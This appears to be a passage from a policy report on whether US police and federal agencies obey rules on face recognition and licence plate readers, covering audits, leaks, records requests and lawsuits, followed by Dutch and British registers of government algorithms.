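Illinois bans the use of license plate readers for immigration enforcement. In 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion reached cameras in several states. Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias then reviewed who was searching the state's data. NPR Illinois (2025) reports that the review found 262 immigration-related searches of the system in suburban Mount Prospect between mid-January and the end of April. It also found that 46 out-of-state agencies had run searches that broke Illinois law.

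The count of 46 agencies is a minimum because reviewers identify immigration searches by the reason the user types, and a user who typed "investigation" would probably have escaped notice. Capitol News Illinois reported that hundreds of outside agencies had access to the data, so most either obeyed the law or left no obvious sign of breaking it.

Giannoulias told Flock to cut off out-of-state agencies and promised regular audits. The first audit, which sampled 12 local agencies, found in August that Flock had let Customs and Border Protection search Illinois cameras under a pilot program. Flock's leadership had not known about the pilot, according to a statement from Giannoulias's office in *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025). Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that the company had "communicated poorly" and paused its federal pilots nationwide. A week later, the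 office found that police in Forest Park had given the same federal agency access to their data through a different vendor, Motorola Solutions, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias audit uncovers Forest Park Police Department sharing license plate reader data*.

The Illinois audits show why a department needs to check both its own staff's searches and the searches outsiders run on its cameras. A police chief who audited only local officers' searches would have missed the federal pilot. The audits do not give a compliance rate. WJBC reported that the office would not discuss the 12 agencies because its investigation was continuing, so the public does not know how many had followed the law.

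Cutting off outsiders did not address misuse by local officers. By October 2026, ABC Chicago had counted at least 14 Chicago-area investigations into alleged police misuse of Flock, according to Miller. In December, the Saline County sheriff suspended the system after prosecutors charged a former deputy with misusing it (Ritter and Parker, 2026, *Saline County Sheriff's Office suspends use of Flock system*).

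### Training records at seven federal agencies

An auditor can also compare the names and dates in a search log with those in a second record, such as a list of staff who have completed training. This avoids the problem of vague reasons.

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) used this method on seven law enforcement agencies in the Homeland Security and Justice departments. Only one, Homeland Security Investigations, a part of ICE, required training during the period studied. From March 2021, its staff had to complete a course before using Clearview AI, a commercial face recognition service, and it added a second course that July. GAO compared the date on which each user finished the training with the searches that user had run through March 2022:

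| Staff | Users | Searches | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before searching | 91 | 2,120 | 23 |
| Not fully trained before searching | 15 | 569 | 38 |
| Total | 106 | 2,689 | 25 |

Compliance with the training requirement was 86 percent when measured by users but 79 percent when measured by searches, because the untrained staff searched more. The second rate matters more to people whose photos staff ran through the system. Officials had not known about the 15 untrained users. One official was supposed to see proof of training before opening each account, but nobody checked the accounts afterward.

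The other six agencies had no training requirement to break. Agencies reported about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, and they ran about 60,000 of them without such a requirement. The FBI had trained only 10 of the 196 staff who used Clearview (5 percent), but this was not a breach. However, FBI officials had inaccurately told the bureau's AI Ethics Council that staff in one unit had to take the training, and the council approved the unit's use of Clearview partly on that basis.

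GAO made ten recommendations, and its status page lists seven as implemented, including all those on training. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. ICE began checking Clearview accounts against training records in June 2024, with a yearly review. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and told staff to stop using them. The three recommendations still open concern privacy reviews, two at Justice and one at Homeland Security. Homeland Security officials said in July 2026 that they were still working on theirs.

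Agencies have carried out a far larger share of GAO's training recommendations than of its 2023 recommendations on federal AI requirements. The training recommendations may have been easier to carry out because each involved one specific change at one agency. But GAO closed them because the agencies had set up rules and checks, and it has not published a new comparison of searches and training dates. The 79 percent figure is therefore still the best available, though ICE has since changed the system it describes.

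### What a log leaves out

Some face searches are missing from the logs that auditors review. Customs and Border Protection could not tell GAO how many its staff had run, because neither the agency nor its two vendors had counted them. At three other agencies, staff ran about 7,700 searches, and headquarters did not know that they were using free trial accounts with Clearview.

An officer can also ask someone else to search. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told GAO that its staff no longer used face recognition services directly but routinely worked with state and local police who might use them. A search that local police run for ATF appears in the local department's log under a local officer's name, so an audit of ATF would not find it.

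A log records which account was used, but the person using it may no longer work for the department. The California auditors had warned that agencies left accounts open too long. The Washington Post later found that a former employee of a Georgia sheriff's office had searched Flock more than 60 times in the five years after leaving, according to Miller. An auditor could catch such accounts by comparing the list of active accounts with the payroll.

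The hardest problem is that the users being checked enter the reasons for their own searches. In Riverside, Illinois, residents and a village trustee found searches of the village's data with reasons such as "LMAO", but only a careless user would enter that. Flock says it automatically blocks immigration searches from reaching Illinois cameras. However, it learned that two searches by an ATF analyst using the Richmond, Virginia, police system had reached Illinois data. Flock found them because the query field contained "ICE", and a user who left out that word would be much harder to catch.

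Austin responded by making officers choose a reason for each search from a list of permitted ones, starting in late April 2025. This prevents blank entries and jokes, but it means that every search will have an acceptable reason on record, whatever the officer's motive. The share of searches with no reason should fall to zero even if officers behave as before.

If a department keeps its search log, an auditor can check the recorded reasons for searches against case files long afterward. Police in Warrenville, Illinois, discovered in September 2026 that an officer might have misused Flock in late 2024 and early 2025. By then, the officer had been off active duty for more than a year.

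## Breaches exposed by reporters, records requests, whistleblowers and lawsuits

Auditors can check search logs only if the agency keeps them and the auditors have the right to read them. Reporters, advocates and plaintiffs usually have no such right, but they have exposed many of the best-known breaches of surveillance rules through leaks, records requests and lawsuits. They normally start with a suspicion about one agency.

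### What a reporter needs

Reporters can get an agency's documents from an insider or by requesting them. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, and every state has its own law for state and local ones. Requesters have to know roughly what to ask for, because officials search only for the records the request describes. FOIA gives agencies 20 working days to respond, though many take far longer. It also lets them withhold records that would reveal law enforcement techniques. Leaks involve no waiting period and can help reporters identify which records to request.

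### ICE's face-scanning app

On June 26, 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which identifies people by their faces or fingerprints. The report relied on a leaked email to everyone in the ICE branch that arrests and deports people. The email told officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which keeps a timeline of federal immigration measures. The Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists May 20 as the date ICE started using the app, 37 days before the public learned of it.

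404 Media then used FOIA to get the app's privacy threshold analysis, a form privacy officers use to decide how much review a system needs. In the form, which they completed before the launch, officials stated that ICE does not let people decline a scan, that officers may scan anyone regardless of citizenship, and that the government keeps the photos for 15 years even when they match nothing.

The form also explained why the app had no privacy impact assessment of its own. One was required, but privacy officers decided that the assessments of older systems already covered the app. In a letter to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that November, EPIC (2025) and 24 other groups objected that one of those assessments was for a database of people whom ICE was already investigating or trying to remove. But officers can point the app at any passerby. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP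 biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* adds that DHS policy calls for a full assessment of mobile apps that collect biometric data. ICE could still claim to have the required paperwork, and outsiders could dispute that claim only because they had the form.

It is less clear whether ICE broke the rule on officers' conduct. DHS Directive 026-11, adopted in September 2023, barred the department from using face recognition as "the sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions". 404 Media reported in October 2025 that ICE officers could apparently treat a match as a definitive finding of immigration status, even against contrary evidence. ICE violated the directive if officers did this and the directive was still in force.

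EPIC and the other groups called the directive the most recent known policy and asked DHS to confirm that it still applied. In February 2026, WIRED reported, based on department records, that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantled its centralized privacy reviews before it approved the app. If so, ICE may not have broken the directive, because DHS had already dropped it. DHS has released no policy for the app despite requests from Congress, according to an advocacy report described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. Without a published policy, nobody outside the department can measure compliance.

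The evidence that the app has caused harm is also weaker than its critics suggest. The groups' letter cites a US citizen in Florida whom ICE wrongly considered deportable after a biometric check. But the news report on that case is from April 2025, a month before ICE says it began using Mobile Fortify, so the error probably came from another system.

DHS first listed the app in its public AI inventory on January 28, 2026. FedScoop's comparison of the two lists implies that the previous update, in July 2025, left it out, although officers had been using it for two months. The public therefore learned of the app from the leak about seven months before the inventory listed it. ICE classed the app as deployed and high-impact and reported that it had an authorization to operate, but marked the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress".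 The field for operator training contains an answer about monitoring protocols, apparently by mistake, so the inventory doesn't show whether ICE had trained its officers. WIRED reported that by early February ICE had used the app 100,000 times, or nearly 400 times a day.

Lawfare argues that pre-deployment testing seems to have become a formality completed alongside deployment, and ICE's entry fits that description. But ICE's unfinished impact assessment was not yet a breach in January, because OMB's deadline was in April. The department's July update gave no completion dates, so it does not show whether ICE met that deadline.

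Customs and Border Protection, which built the app, confirmed that its agents used it. DHS told 404 Media that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", and it did not answer FedScoop's questions in January. Nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using the app in September 2025, but ICE kept using it.

### Live face recognition in New Orleans

Before the breach that became famous, New Orleans police had already used face recognition for years without the city's permission, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In 2022, the City Council passed an ordinance that permitted searches for specific suspects in violent crimes and banned face recognition as a general "surveillance tool". For each search, police had to send a still image to a state center in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners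 had to agree on a match. Police also had to report their searches to the council.

From early 2023, some New Orleans police officers received facial recognition alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. The group had installed more than 200 cameras that compared passing faces with a watch list. When the software found a match, an app sent officers the person's name and location. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (May 2025) revealed the arrangement more than two years after it began.

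The Post's reporters compared police reports and court records with Project NOLA's Facebook posts. They found dozens of arrests in which the cameras played a role. In at least four, the person arrested was charged only with nonviolent crimes. In most of the cases with detailed records, officers did not mention the face match in their reports. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council.

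Those council reports listed only one arrest since October 2022 that resulted from the approved procedure, while Project NOLA claimed a role in at least 34. If both counts are right, the approved procedure led to about 3 percent of the arrests involving face recognition. Nobody can verify Project NOLA's count because the city does not track such arrests. A police sergeant also told the Post that Lagarde sometimes exaggerates the technology's role.

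Lagarde says the program was never a secret, according to Michigan Public (2025). That is partly true, since Project NOLA wrote on Facebook in 2023 that its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". Comparing those posts with the police reports to the council would have revealed the conflict, but apparently nobody did so in public for two years.

The department replied that it does not "own, rely on, manage, or condone" its officers' use of AI connected with the cameras. District Attorney Jason Williams compared Lagarde to a neighbor who looks out of a window and calls the police. That comparison fits an unprompted tip, which the ordinance was hardly meant to forbid, better than it fits a case the Post reconstructed involving a stolen phone. A detective sent Lagarde still images of the suspect, Lagarde used face recognition to suggest a name, and the detective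 obtained a warrant. Lagarde then put the suspect on the watch list, and the cameras alerted police a few days later. The police sergeant maintained that the detective had asked only for video.

Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the phone alerts in early April 2025, after a captain flagged them as a possible problem during a review. The Post had begun requesting records about the alerts in February, so the review may have been a response to the reporters. Project NOLA's staff kept receiving the alerts, and Lagarde said they passed the locations of wanted suspects to police by phone, text and email.

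Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, kept filing records requests after national press coverage faded. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article, describes emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde photos in November 2025 so that Project NOLA could locate suspects. Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers, but the police department dismissed it, saying that asking Project NOLA to run a photo was not a "use" of face recognition. On that reading, police could avoid nearly every limit in the ordinance by asking someone else to operate the software.

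Stanley concludes that the practice probably continues, though Wollenweber has received no records from after November. In one email, Lagarde wrote to a detective about switching Project NOLA "back on" for the police and reactivating the detective's account. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* offers an innocent explanation. Project NOLA had cut off officers' remote access to its cameras in September, because the department had given homicide footage to a television production company, and restored it in November. The live alerts stayed off. The photo requests are stronger evidence, because the emails show what the officers wanted.

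The council considered an ordinance that would have let police and their contractors use live face recognition, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025. The 2022 rules therefore still applied when the officers sent their photos.

### Immigration searches in license plate logs

Search logs are public records in many places, so reporters can request the same data an auditor would use. In May 2025, 404 Media found that local police had searched license plate cameras at the request of federal authorities, which gave federal agents a way around limits on their access. The Illinois review of outside searches followed that season, and reporters elsewhere began asking their local police for logs.

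California has barred police from sharing license plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies since it passed SB 34 in 2015. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained logs showing that police in Oakland and San Francisco had processed more than 200 searches for federal agencies since August 2024, according to Particle News' *Oakland and San Francisco police review federal access to license plate data*. The agencies included ICE, the FBI and the Postal Inspection Service, so not all of the searches were for immigration enforcement. The California Highway Patrol searched Oakland's data once on April 22, 2025, and listed the reason as "ICE case". The Standard published its findings 83 days later, on July 14.

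Oakland's police responded the same day. Oakland Police Department's *OPD Response to San Francisco Standard Article* (2025) quotes two versions of the Standard's claim, the first being that "Oakland cops gave ICE license plate data". The department called both misleading because no Oakland officer had been involved. That matters for deciding who broke the law, and the Highway Patrol opened an investigation of its own search. But Oakland had decided which agencies could search its cameras. Its safeguard was a request form that required them to be "in compliance" with state law. Occupy SF's *Did OPD provide ICE with surveillance camera data?* (2025) reprints the department's statement that it was checking whether its partners were complying. Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate, doubted that Oakland could police a network of that size.

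A log can also give no sign that a search was federal. The Institute for Justice's *San Jose License Plate Readers* alleges that federal agents repeatedly got into San Jose's database with the help of passwords they had persuaded local officers to share. The Institute is challenging San Jose's cameras in court, so it is not a neutral source. If it is right, the log lists those searches under local officers' names, like the searches that local police run for ATF.

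### Suing over a breach

A lawsuit can force an agency to answer questions under oath and hand over documents, which a reporter cannot do. But the plaintiff must have standing, the legal right to bring the case. Federal courts require the plaintiff to show a concrete injury. California courts are less strict in matters of public concern, where a citizen may ask for a writ of mandate, an order that makes officials perform a legal duty.

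The clearest injury is the wrongful arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio, described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to the complaint, department policy allowed officers to use face recognition only for leads, but the detective relied on a match alone. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit and wrote that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

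Osorio is suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution, so the court can consider the department's policy as evidence but would not enforce the policy itself. The ruling does not decide the facts, and the judge denied the detective qualified immunity, a defense that protects officials from many suits, only at this stage of the case. Few people can bring such a case, because a suspect has to learn that police used face recognition, and New Orleans officers usually left it out of their reports.

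Surveillance ordinances let people sue without first being arrested. In San Diego, residents sued in December 2024 over "Smart Streetlight" cameras with license plate readers that police had installed before that summer's Pride events. They alleged that police had skipped the public review and council approval required by the city's ordinance (KPBS, 2024). The city did not immediately comment. Because police had announced the cameras themselves, the plaintiffs could identify the alleged violation from the ordinance and a list of approved locations, without a leak.

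Lawsuits filed for other reasons also make documents public. People who observed ICE arrests in Maine have sued over what they describe as retaliation with surveillance tools, including Mobile Fortify. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court records in the case show how ICE's data on a person can reach the officers who screen travelers at the border.

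### Secure Justice against San Francisco

Secure Justice is a small California nonprofit led by Hofer, who helped draft San Francisco's surveillance ordinance. It sent the city a written notice of violations in June 2023 and sued in July 2024, long after the required 30-day wait had ended.

The group made two very different complaints, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. One was that the police had failed for four years to submit 42 required use policies. This breach was never hidden, because the city publishes lists of its surveillance technology and of the policies the Board of Supervisors has approved. The Controller's auditors counted only 22 police technologies without a policy, probably because they divided up the equipment differently than the group did.

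The other complaint was that officers had evaded the city's ban on face recognition by asking neighboring forces to run searches for them. Reporters had exposed that practice in May 2024, nearly five years after the ban. The police admitted to six cases and blamed most of them on two officers. Secure Justice thinks there were more. Six is best read as a minimum, because a department that searches its own files for violations will not find requests that officers made by phone.

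No ruling on the merits of the suit appears to be public. Only three police technologies had approved policies in the city's March 2026 inventory, so the missing documents had still not been produced 20 months after the suit was filed.

In response, San Francisco Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill on September 30, 2025 to stop courts from awarding legal fees to people who win cases under the ordinance, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Dorsey called the ordinance "absurdly detailed and onerous" and complained of "baseless but costly lawsuits" that had wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only winners receive fee awards, so ending them would deter strong cases as well as weak ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, defended the right to sue. It noted that the city spent about $70 million between 2010 and 2023 settling suits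 over police misconduct of all kinds, which it regards as compensation for injuries. Those settlements are weak evidence about the ordinance, since most people affected by a missing use policy have lost no money and cannot show much harm.

Dorsey's objection to the cost has some merit in a case like *Williams v. San Francisco*, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse documents. Protesters sued in October 2020 over police monitoring of live cameras during that year's demonstrations. A judge ruled on summary judgment in February 2022, and the case was still open at the end of 2024, more than four years after it began.

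### Secure Justice against Oakland

Hofer's group, Secure Justice, sued Oakland's police and City Attorney's Office in September 2021. Its *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) concerned, among other things, the unlawful sharing of license plate data. Oakland settled in 2024 and promised to follow a revised order on its plate readers.

Secure Justice sued Oakland again in November 2025. According to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025), the group alleges that the city began violating the revised order "from the first day it went into effect" and let federal and out-of-state agencies search its data. The group wants the court to stop Oakland from using plate readers altogether. Hofer says the police told him they had changed none of their practices despite the press coverage. The city had not publicly responded when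 the suit became news.

The petition cites logs with "millions of searches by external agencies". This total overstates the problem, because SB 34 allows sharing with other California agencies, and a single search of a shared network can enter the log of every city in it. The relevant count is searches by federal or out-of-state agencies, or by Californians acting for them.

A month later, the City Council voted to expand the police camera network (Local News Matters, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025). In June 2026, the city's privacy commission had another revised plate reader policy on its agenda (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, *Meeting Agenda*, 2026). The second suit appears to be unresolved. Five years of litigation have so far produced a settlement and new rules, but no independent finding on whether the police obey them.

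California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued El Cajon in October 2025 because the city had refused to stop sharing license plate data with other states, Tamrat reports in the San Diego newspaper *Voice & Viewpoint*. In his *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, Bonta asked for a writ of mandate and an injunction, with a hearing due in February 2026. El Cajon did not hide its sharing, so the state had only to establish what the law requires.

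### Whistleblowers

Hardly any public whistleblower cases concern the rules on government AI. The person who leaked ICE's email is anonymous, and the email announced a tool but didn't describe a violation. The captain who questioned the alerts in New Orleans did so inside the department, and the public learned of it from the Post.

The closest whistleblower cases involve surveillance and data. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave reporters documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk. It had done so since 2006 under secret court orders, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law cited in those orders did not permit it. In August 2025, Charles Borges, then the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a complaint alleging that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had copied a national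 database of Social Security records to a cloud system without adequate security controls. The agency said the data were secure.

Federal employees have fairly broad protection on paper. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars agencies from punishing staff who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of a "law, rule, or regulation", gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The protection covers disclosures to the press unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency cannot remove this protection through its own regulations, siding with Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the Transportation Security Administration had fired for telling a reporter about canceled missions.

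The gaps matter a good deal for AI rules:

- An employee who reports a skipped impact assessment has to argue that an OMB memo counts as a "rule", or that skipping the assessment was an abuse of authority or gross mismanagement. The act does not mention such memos.
- Staff at the FBI and the intelligence agencies fall under separate and narrower rules.
- Employees of federal contractors have protection when they report to bodies such as Congress, an inspector general or GAO, but not when they go to a reporter. Contractors build or run much of the government's AI.
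- Appeals go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which could not decide any between January 2017 and March 2022 because it had too few members. More than 3,000 cases piled up.

Local police employees depend on state law for whistleblower protection. California protects employees who report a violation to a supervisor or a government agency, but the statute doesn't mention journalists. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, such as a privacy officer's memo criticizing a camera system. Some newer laws concern AI whistleblowers, but one of them, California's SB 53 of 2025, protects people who work for the companies that develop the most advanced models, not the officials who use them.

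The San Francisco Controller's Office runs a hotline for reports of fraud, waste and abuse of city resources, but officers may not think of an improper face search as that kind of abuse. The police misconduct settlements that EFF cites include some for wrongfully firing whistleblowers, which is unlikely to encourage officers to call.

### How long breaches lasted

Detection lag is the time from the start of a breach to its public discovery. For breaches that nobody hid, the table instead gives the time until someone took formal action.

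| Case | Rule at issue | Who found it | Detection lag | Consequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's Mobile Fortify | DHS limit on face matches as sole basis for enforcement, possibly withdrawn | A leaker and 404 Media | 37 days for the app; up to 5 months for how officers used matches | Listed in the AI inventory after 8 months; use continued |
| New Orleans live alerts | 2022 city ordinance | The Washington Post | More than 2 years | Phone alerts stopped; officers still sent photos in November 2025 |
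| Highway Patrol search of Oakland's plate data | SB 34 | San Francisco Standard | 83 days | Internal investigations |
| San Francisco face searches through other forces | 2019 city ban | Reporters | Up to 5 years | Police admitted six cases |
| San Francisco's missing use policies | 2019 city ordinance | Visible in city lists | None; 3.5 years to Secure Justice's notice | Lawsuit; most policies still missing in March 2026 |
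| Oakland's plate data sharing (alleged) | SB 34, city policy, 2024 settlement | Secure Justice, from logs | Up to 16 months from the cameras' launch to the suit | Second lawsuit; council expanded the network |
| San Diego's streetlight cameras (alleged) | City surveillance ordinance | Police announced the cameras | None; about 5 months to the suit | Lawsuit |
| Osorio's arrest in Kentucky (alleged) | Police department policy | The arrested man | Arrest in 2024, charges dropped in 2025 | Charges dropped; lawsuit proceeding |

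Breaches were discovered fastest when a dated record existed and someone handed it over. Discovery took longest when officers got help from outside their own department, as happened with a nonprofit in New Orleans and neighboring forces in San Francisco, and their own agencies' records contained little or nothing about that help. The consequences were mild in nearly every case and were no stronger when a breach was discovered early.

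### Why these cases give no rate

The lags in the table are probably shorter than typical, because the table leaves out breaches that nobody has discovered yet. If 100 agencies began breaking a rule on the same day and reporters caught 10 of them within a year, after six months on average, a list compiled at the end of that year would show an average lag of six months. The other 90 agencies would already have gone undetected for a year.

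The cases also come from places where someone was looking. Hofer has followed Oakland and San Francisco for years. The Lens' *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (2025) is an opinion piece by a researcher who had spent years on records requests about the New Orleans police. A city with the same practices but nobody investigating them would be missing from the table. After 404 Media showed what plate reader logs contain, other newsrooms asked for them, so immigration searches may now seem more common than, for example, improper drone flights, for which no equivalent log exists.

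Some entries may also turn out not to be breaches. A plaintiff's petition gives one side of a dispute, and courts close some suits early. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moore v. City and County of San Francisco* records a driver's suit over the city's license plate readers that opened in December 2025 and closed the next month.

A breach rate has to count the agencies whose records turned out to be clean, but news reports rarely mention them. Reporters could estimate the rate by sending the same request to a random sample of agencies. If they asked 200 police departments for one month of plate searches, 140 complied, and 28 of those logs contained searches made for federal immigration agents, the rate would be 20 percent among the departments that answered. Among all 200, it would be between 14 and 44 percent, depending on what the other 60 departments' logs contained.

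## Registers and audits in other countries

Four other national governments have set comparable rules for their own use of AI. The Dutch evidence is the strongest, because the national auditor has counted systems and also tested individual algorithms. In Britain, Canada and Australia, the evidence mostly shows whether agencies published something.

### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks the government's work for parliament, much as GAO does in the United States. The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so in 2021 the Court wrote its own, in consultation with many agencies, and then tested nine algorithms against them. Three met every requirement, according to the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Those three are used to decide whether people are medically fit to drive, match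 traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and check benefit payments.

The six failures were not equally serious. The agencies that run Covid business support, housing benefits and state pensions had weak general IT controls. The other three algorithms failed on several counts:

- The police did not check for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely.
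- The National Office for Identity Data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photos correctly.
- The migration directorate, like the identity office, had outsourced its algorithm without agreeing with the contractor who was responsible for what.

Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a governmentwide compliance rate, and the test was strict, since one weak control was enough to fail. But the auditors checked systems in use against a single standard, and no US inspector general did that across agencies.

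The state secretary for digitization promised immediate action. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with the state secretary's intentions. It also warned that switching off an algorithm, the remedy OMB prescribes for noncompliant AI, has its own risks. After the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

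In its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) recommended constant checks for bias. Four years later, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter from the Dutch interior ministry, described a study of software that picks which applications or files an official should examine. Agencies had taken first steps toward testing this software for discrimination but had not made the tests routine. They also did not mention the software in the decisions they sent to people, although the data protection authority had advised them to disclose it.

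The agencies said that an employee always reviews the file before making a decision with legal effects, and that they neither keep nor share the software's selections. Not keeping or sharing them protects the people selected but leaves auditors no record to compare with the final decisions. The study relied on what agencies told the researchers, and the ministry cautioned that it was too limited to generalize from.

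### 433 Dutch AI systems

For its 2024 count, the Court asked 70 organizations to list the AI they were using, along with any they had tried in the previous five years. All of them replied, and they listed 433 systems. The Court's full report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), gives these results:

| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the public Algorithm Register | 22 of 433 systems | 5% |
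| Had a risk assessment | 132 of 287 in use or on trial | 46% |
| Had no risk assessment | 81 of 287 | 28% |
| Organization did not know if it had one | 74 of 287 | 26% |
| Rated high-risk by its own organization | 30 of 287 | 10% |
| Organization did not know if it worked as expected | 42 of 120 in use | 35% |

The 5 percent of systems that were registered is not a compliance rate, because many of the 433 systems never had to be in the register and ministries had until the end of 2025 to register their high-risk AI. The total also includes 141 systems that organizations had already abandoned and 167 experiments. If all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the registered share of systems in use would be 18 percent.

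The figures on risk assessment are better evidence of how carefully organizations worked, but the Court did not check the answers. The share with a finished assessment was 46 percent, and it would be 72 percent if every "don't know" stood for a finished assessment. Some of the assessments were quick scans, and most dealt with privacy. Some organizations said their experiments were too new to assess, but that explanation is weaker for the systems that organizations themselves rated high-risk, a third of which had no assessment.

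The Netherlands Court of Audit also warns, in the English summary of *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), that organizations have an incentive to choose a low risk rating. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems have to meet strict requirements, while minimal-risk systems face no further duties. Three organizations rated their fingerprint-matching systems differently, one as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. They may have had good reasons, because the category depends on what a system is used for. But two offices of the US Justice Department also disagreed about a single tool, PATTERN.

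Dutch government organizations can also overlook AI that they acquire through contracts. They had bought 83 of their 287 current systems from outside suppliers, and one organization told the Netherlands Court of Audit that it could realistically acquire AI without knowing it. GAO later found that the IRS had done so.

### Progress in the Dutch register

In answers to questions in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government agreed that such systems need a thorough risk analysis and added that the AI Act would make one compulsory for high-risk systems. Members also pressed ministries to fill the register, which grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, including entries from local governments. In the letter that gave those totals, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025) declined to make registration a legal duty for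 now. It preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check. It also asked the government's internal audit service to test whether the register was complete and of good quality, but no result appears to be public.

According to the Dutch government's yearly management report, *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, ministries had eight registered high-risk AI systems in 2025, up from four in 2024. The number of registered algorithms with direct legal consequences for citizens rose from 89 to 160. The report also states that every ministry has finished registering its high-risk AI.

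The management report's count of eight is far below the 30 high-risk systems that organizations declared to the Court in 2024. Both figures can be right, because the Court's 30 included experiments and covered independent bodies such as the police, while the management report covers ministries. Some organizations may also have lowered their systems' risk ratings before the deadline, but the totals alone don't show whether they did.

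Figures for single agencies also suggest that the register is some way from complete. The police told the Court that they used 23 AI systems, but the register had six police entries, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025). The government's enterprise agency identified 38 algorithms in a special search and published nine of them, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer. Neither gap proves a breach, because ministries had promised to register high-risk AI first and could register the lower categories later.

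The Dutch government is also considering whether to make human rights assessments more binding for some kinds of algorithm. State Secretary van Marum promised parliament an answer by the end of 2026.

### Britain's transparency records

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing how a British public body uses an algorithmic tool and why. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The minister Clark (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Public Sector*, that the duty also covers other public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public. The duty applies only to tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact directly with people. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions where publication could, for instance,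 harm law enforcement or help people game a process.

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | More than 70 |
| After the end of 2025 | 125 |

The March 2024 figure comes from Computer Weekly, which also reported a survey by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Of the 32 organizations that answered, eight (25 percent) said they were "always or usually compliant with the standard". The organizations assessed themselves around the time the standard became compulsory, so the other 24 had not necessarily broken a rule.

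In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinizes government spending, criticized slow progress on transparency as a threat to public trust and pointed to the 33 records. That May, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the government's Data in government blog, reported that officials had added 53 records in 12 months.

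The government then promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every tool that departments had identified by March that year as covered by the rule. It did so, according to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's AI policy website. Unlike the rule, the promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies, tools adopted after March 2025, or tools that departments had failed to identify.

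The 125 records therefore aren't enough to calculate a compliance rate. If departments and the public bodies bound by the rule had 150 qualifying tools, the records would cover about five in six of them, but if they had 600, about four in five would be missing. Officials have the list of tools that departments identified. If they published the number of tools on it and the number of exemptions, outsiders could at least check whether departments had met the promise.

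### Canada's register of 409 systems

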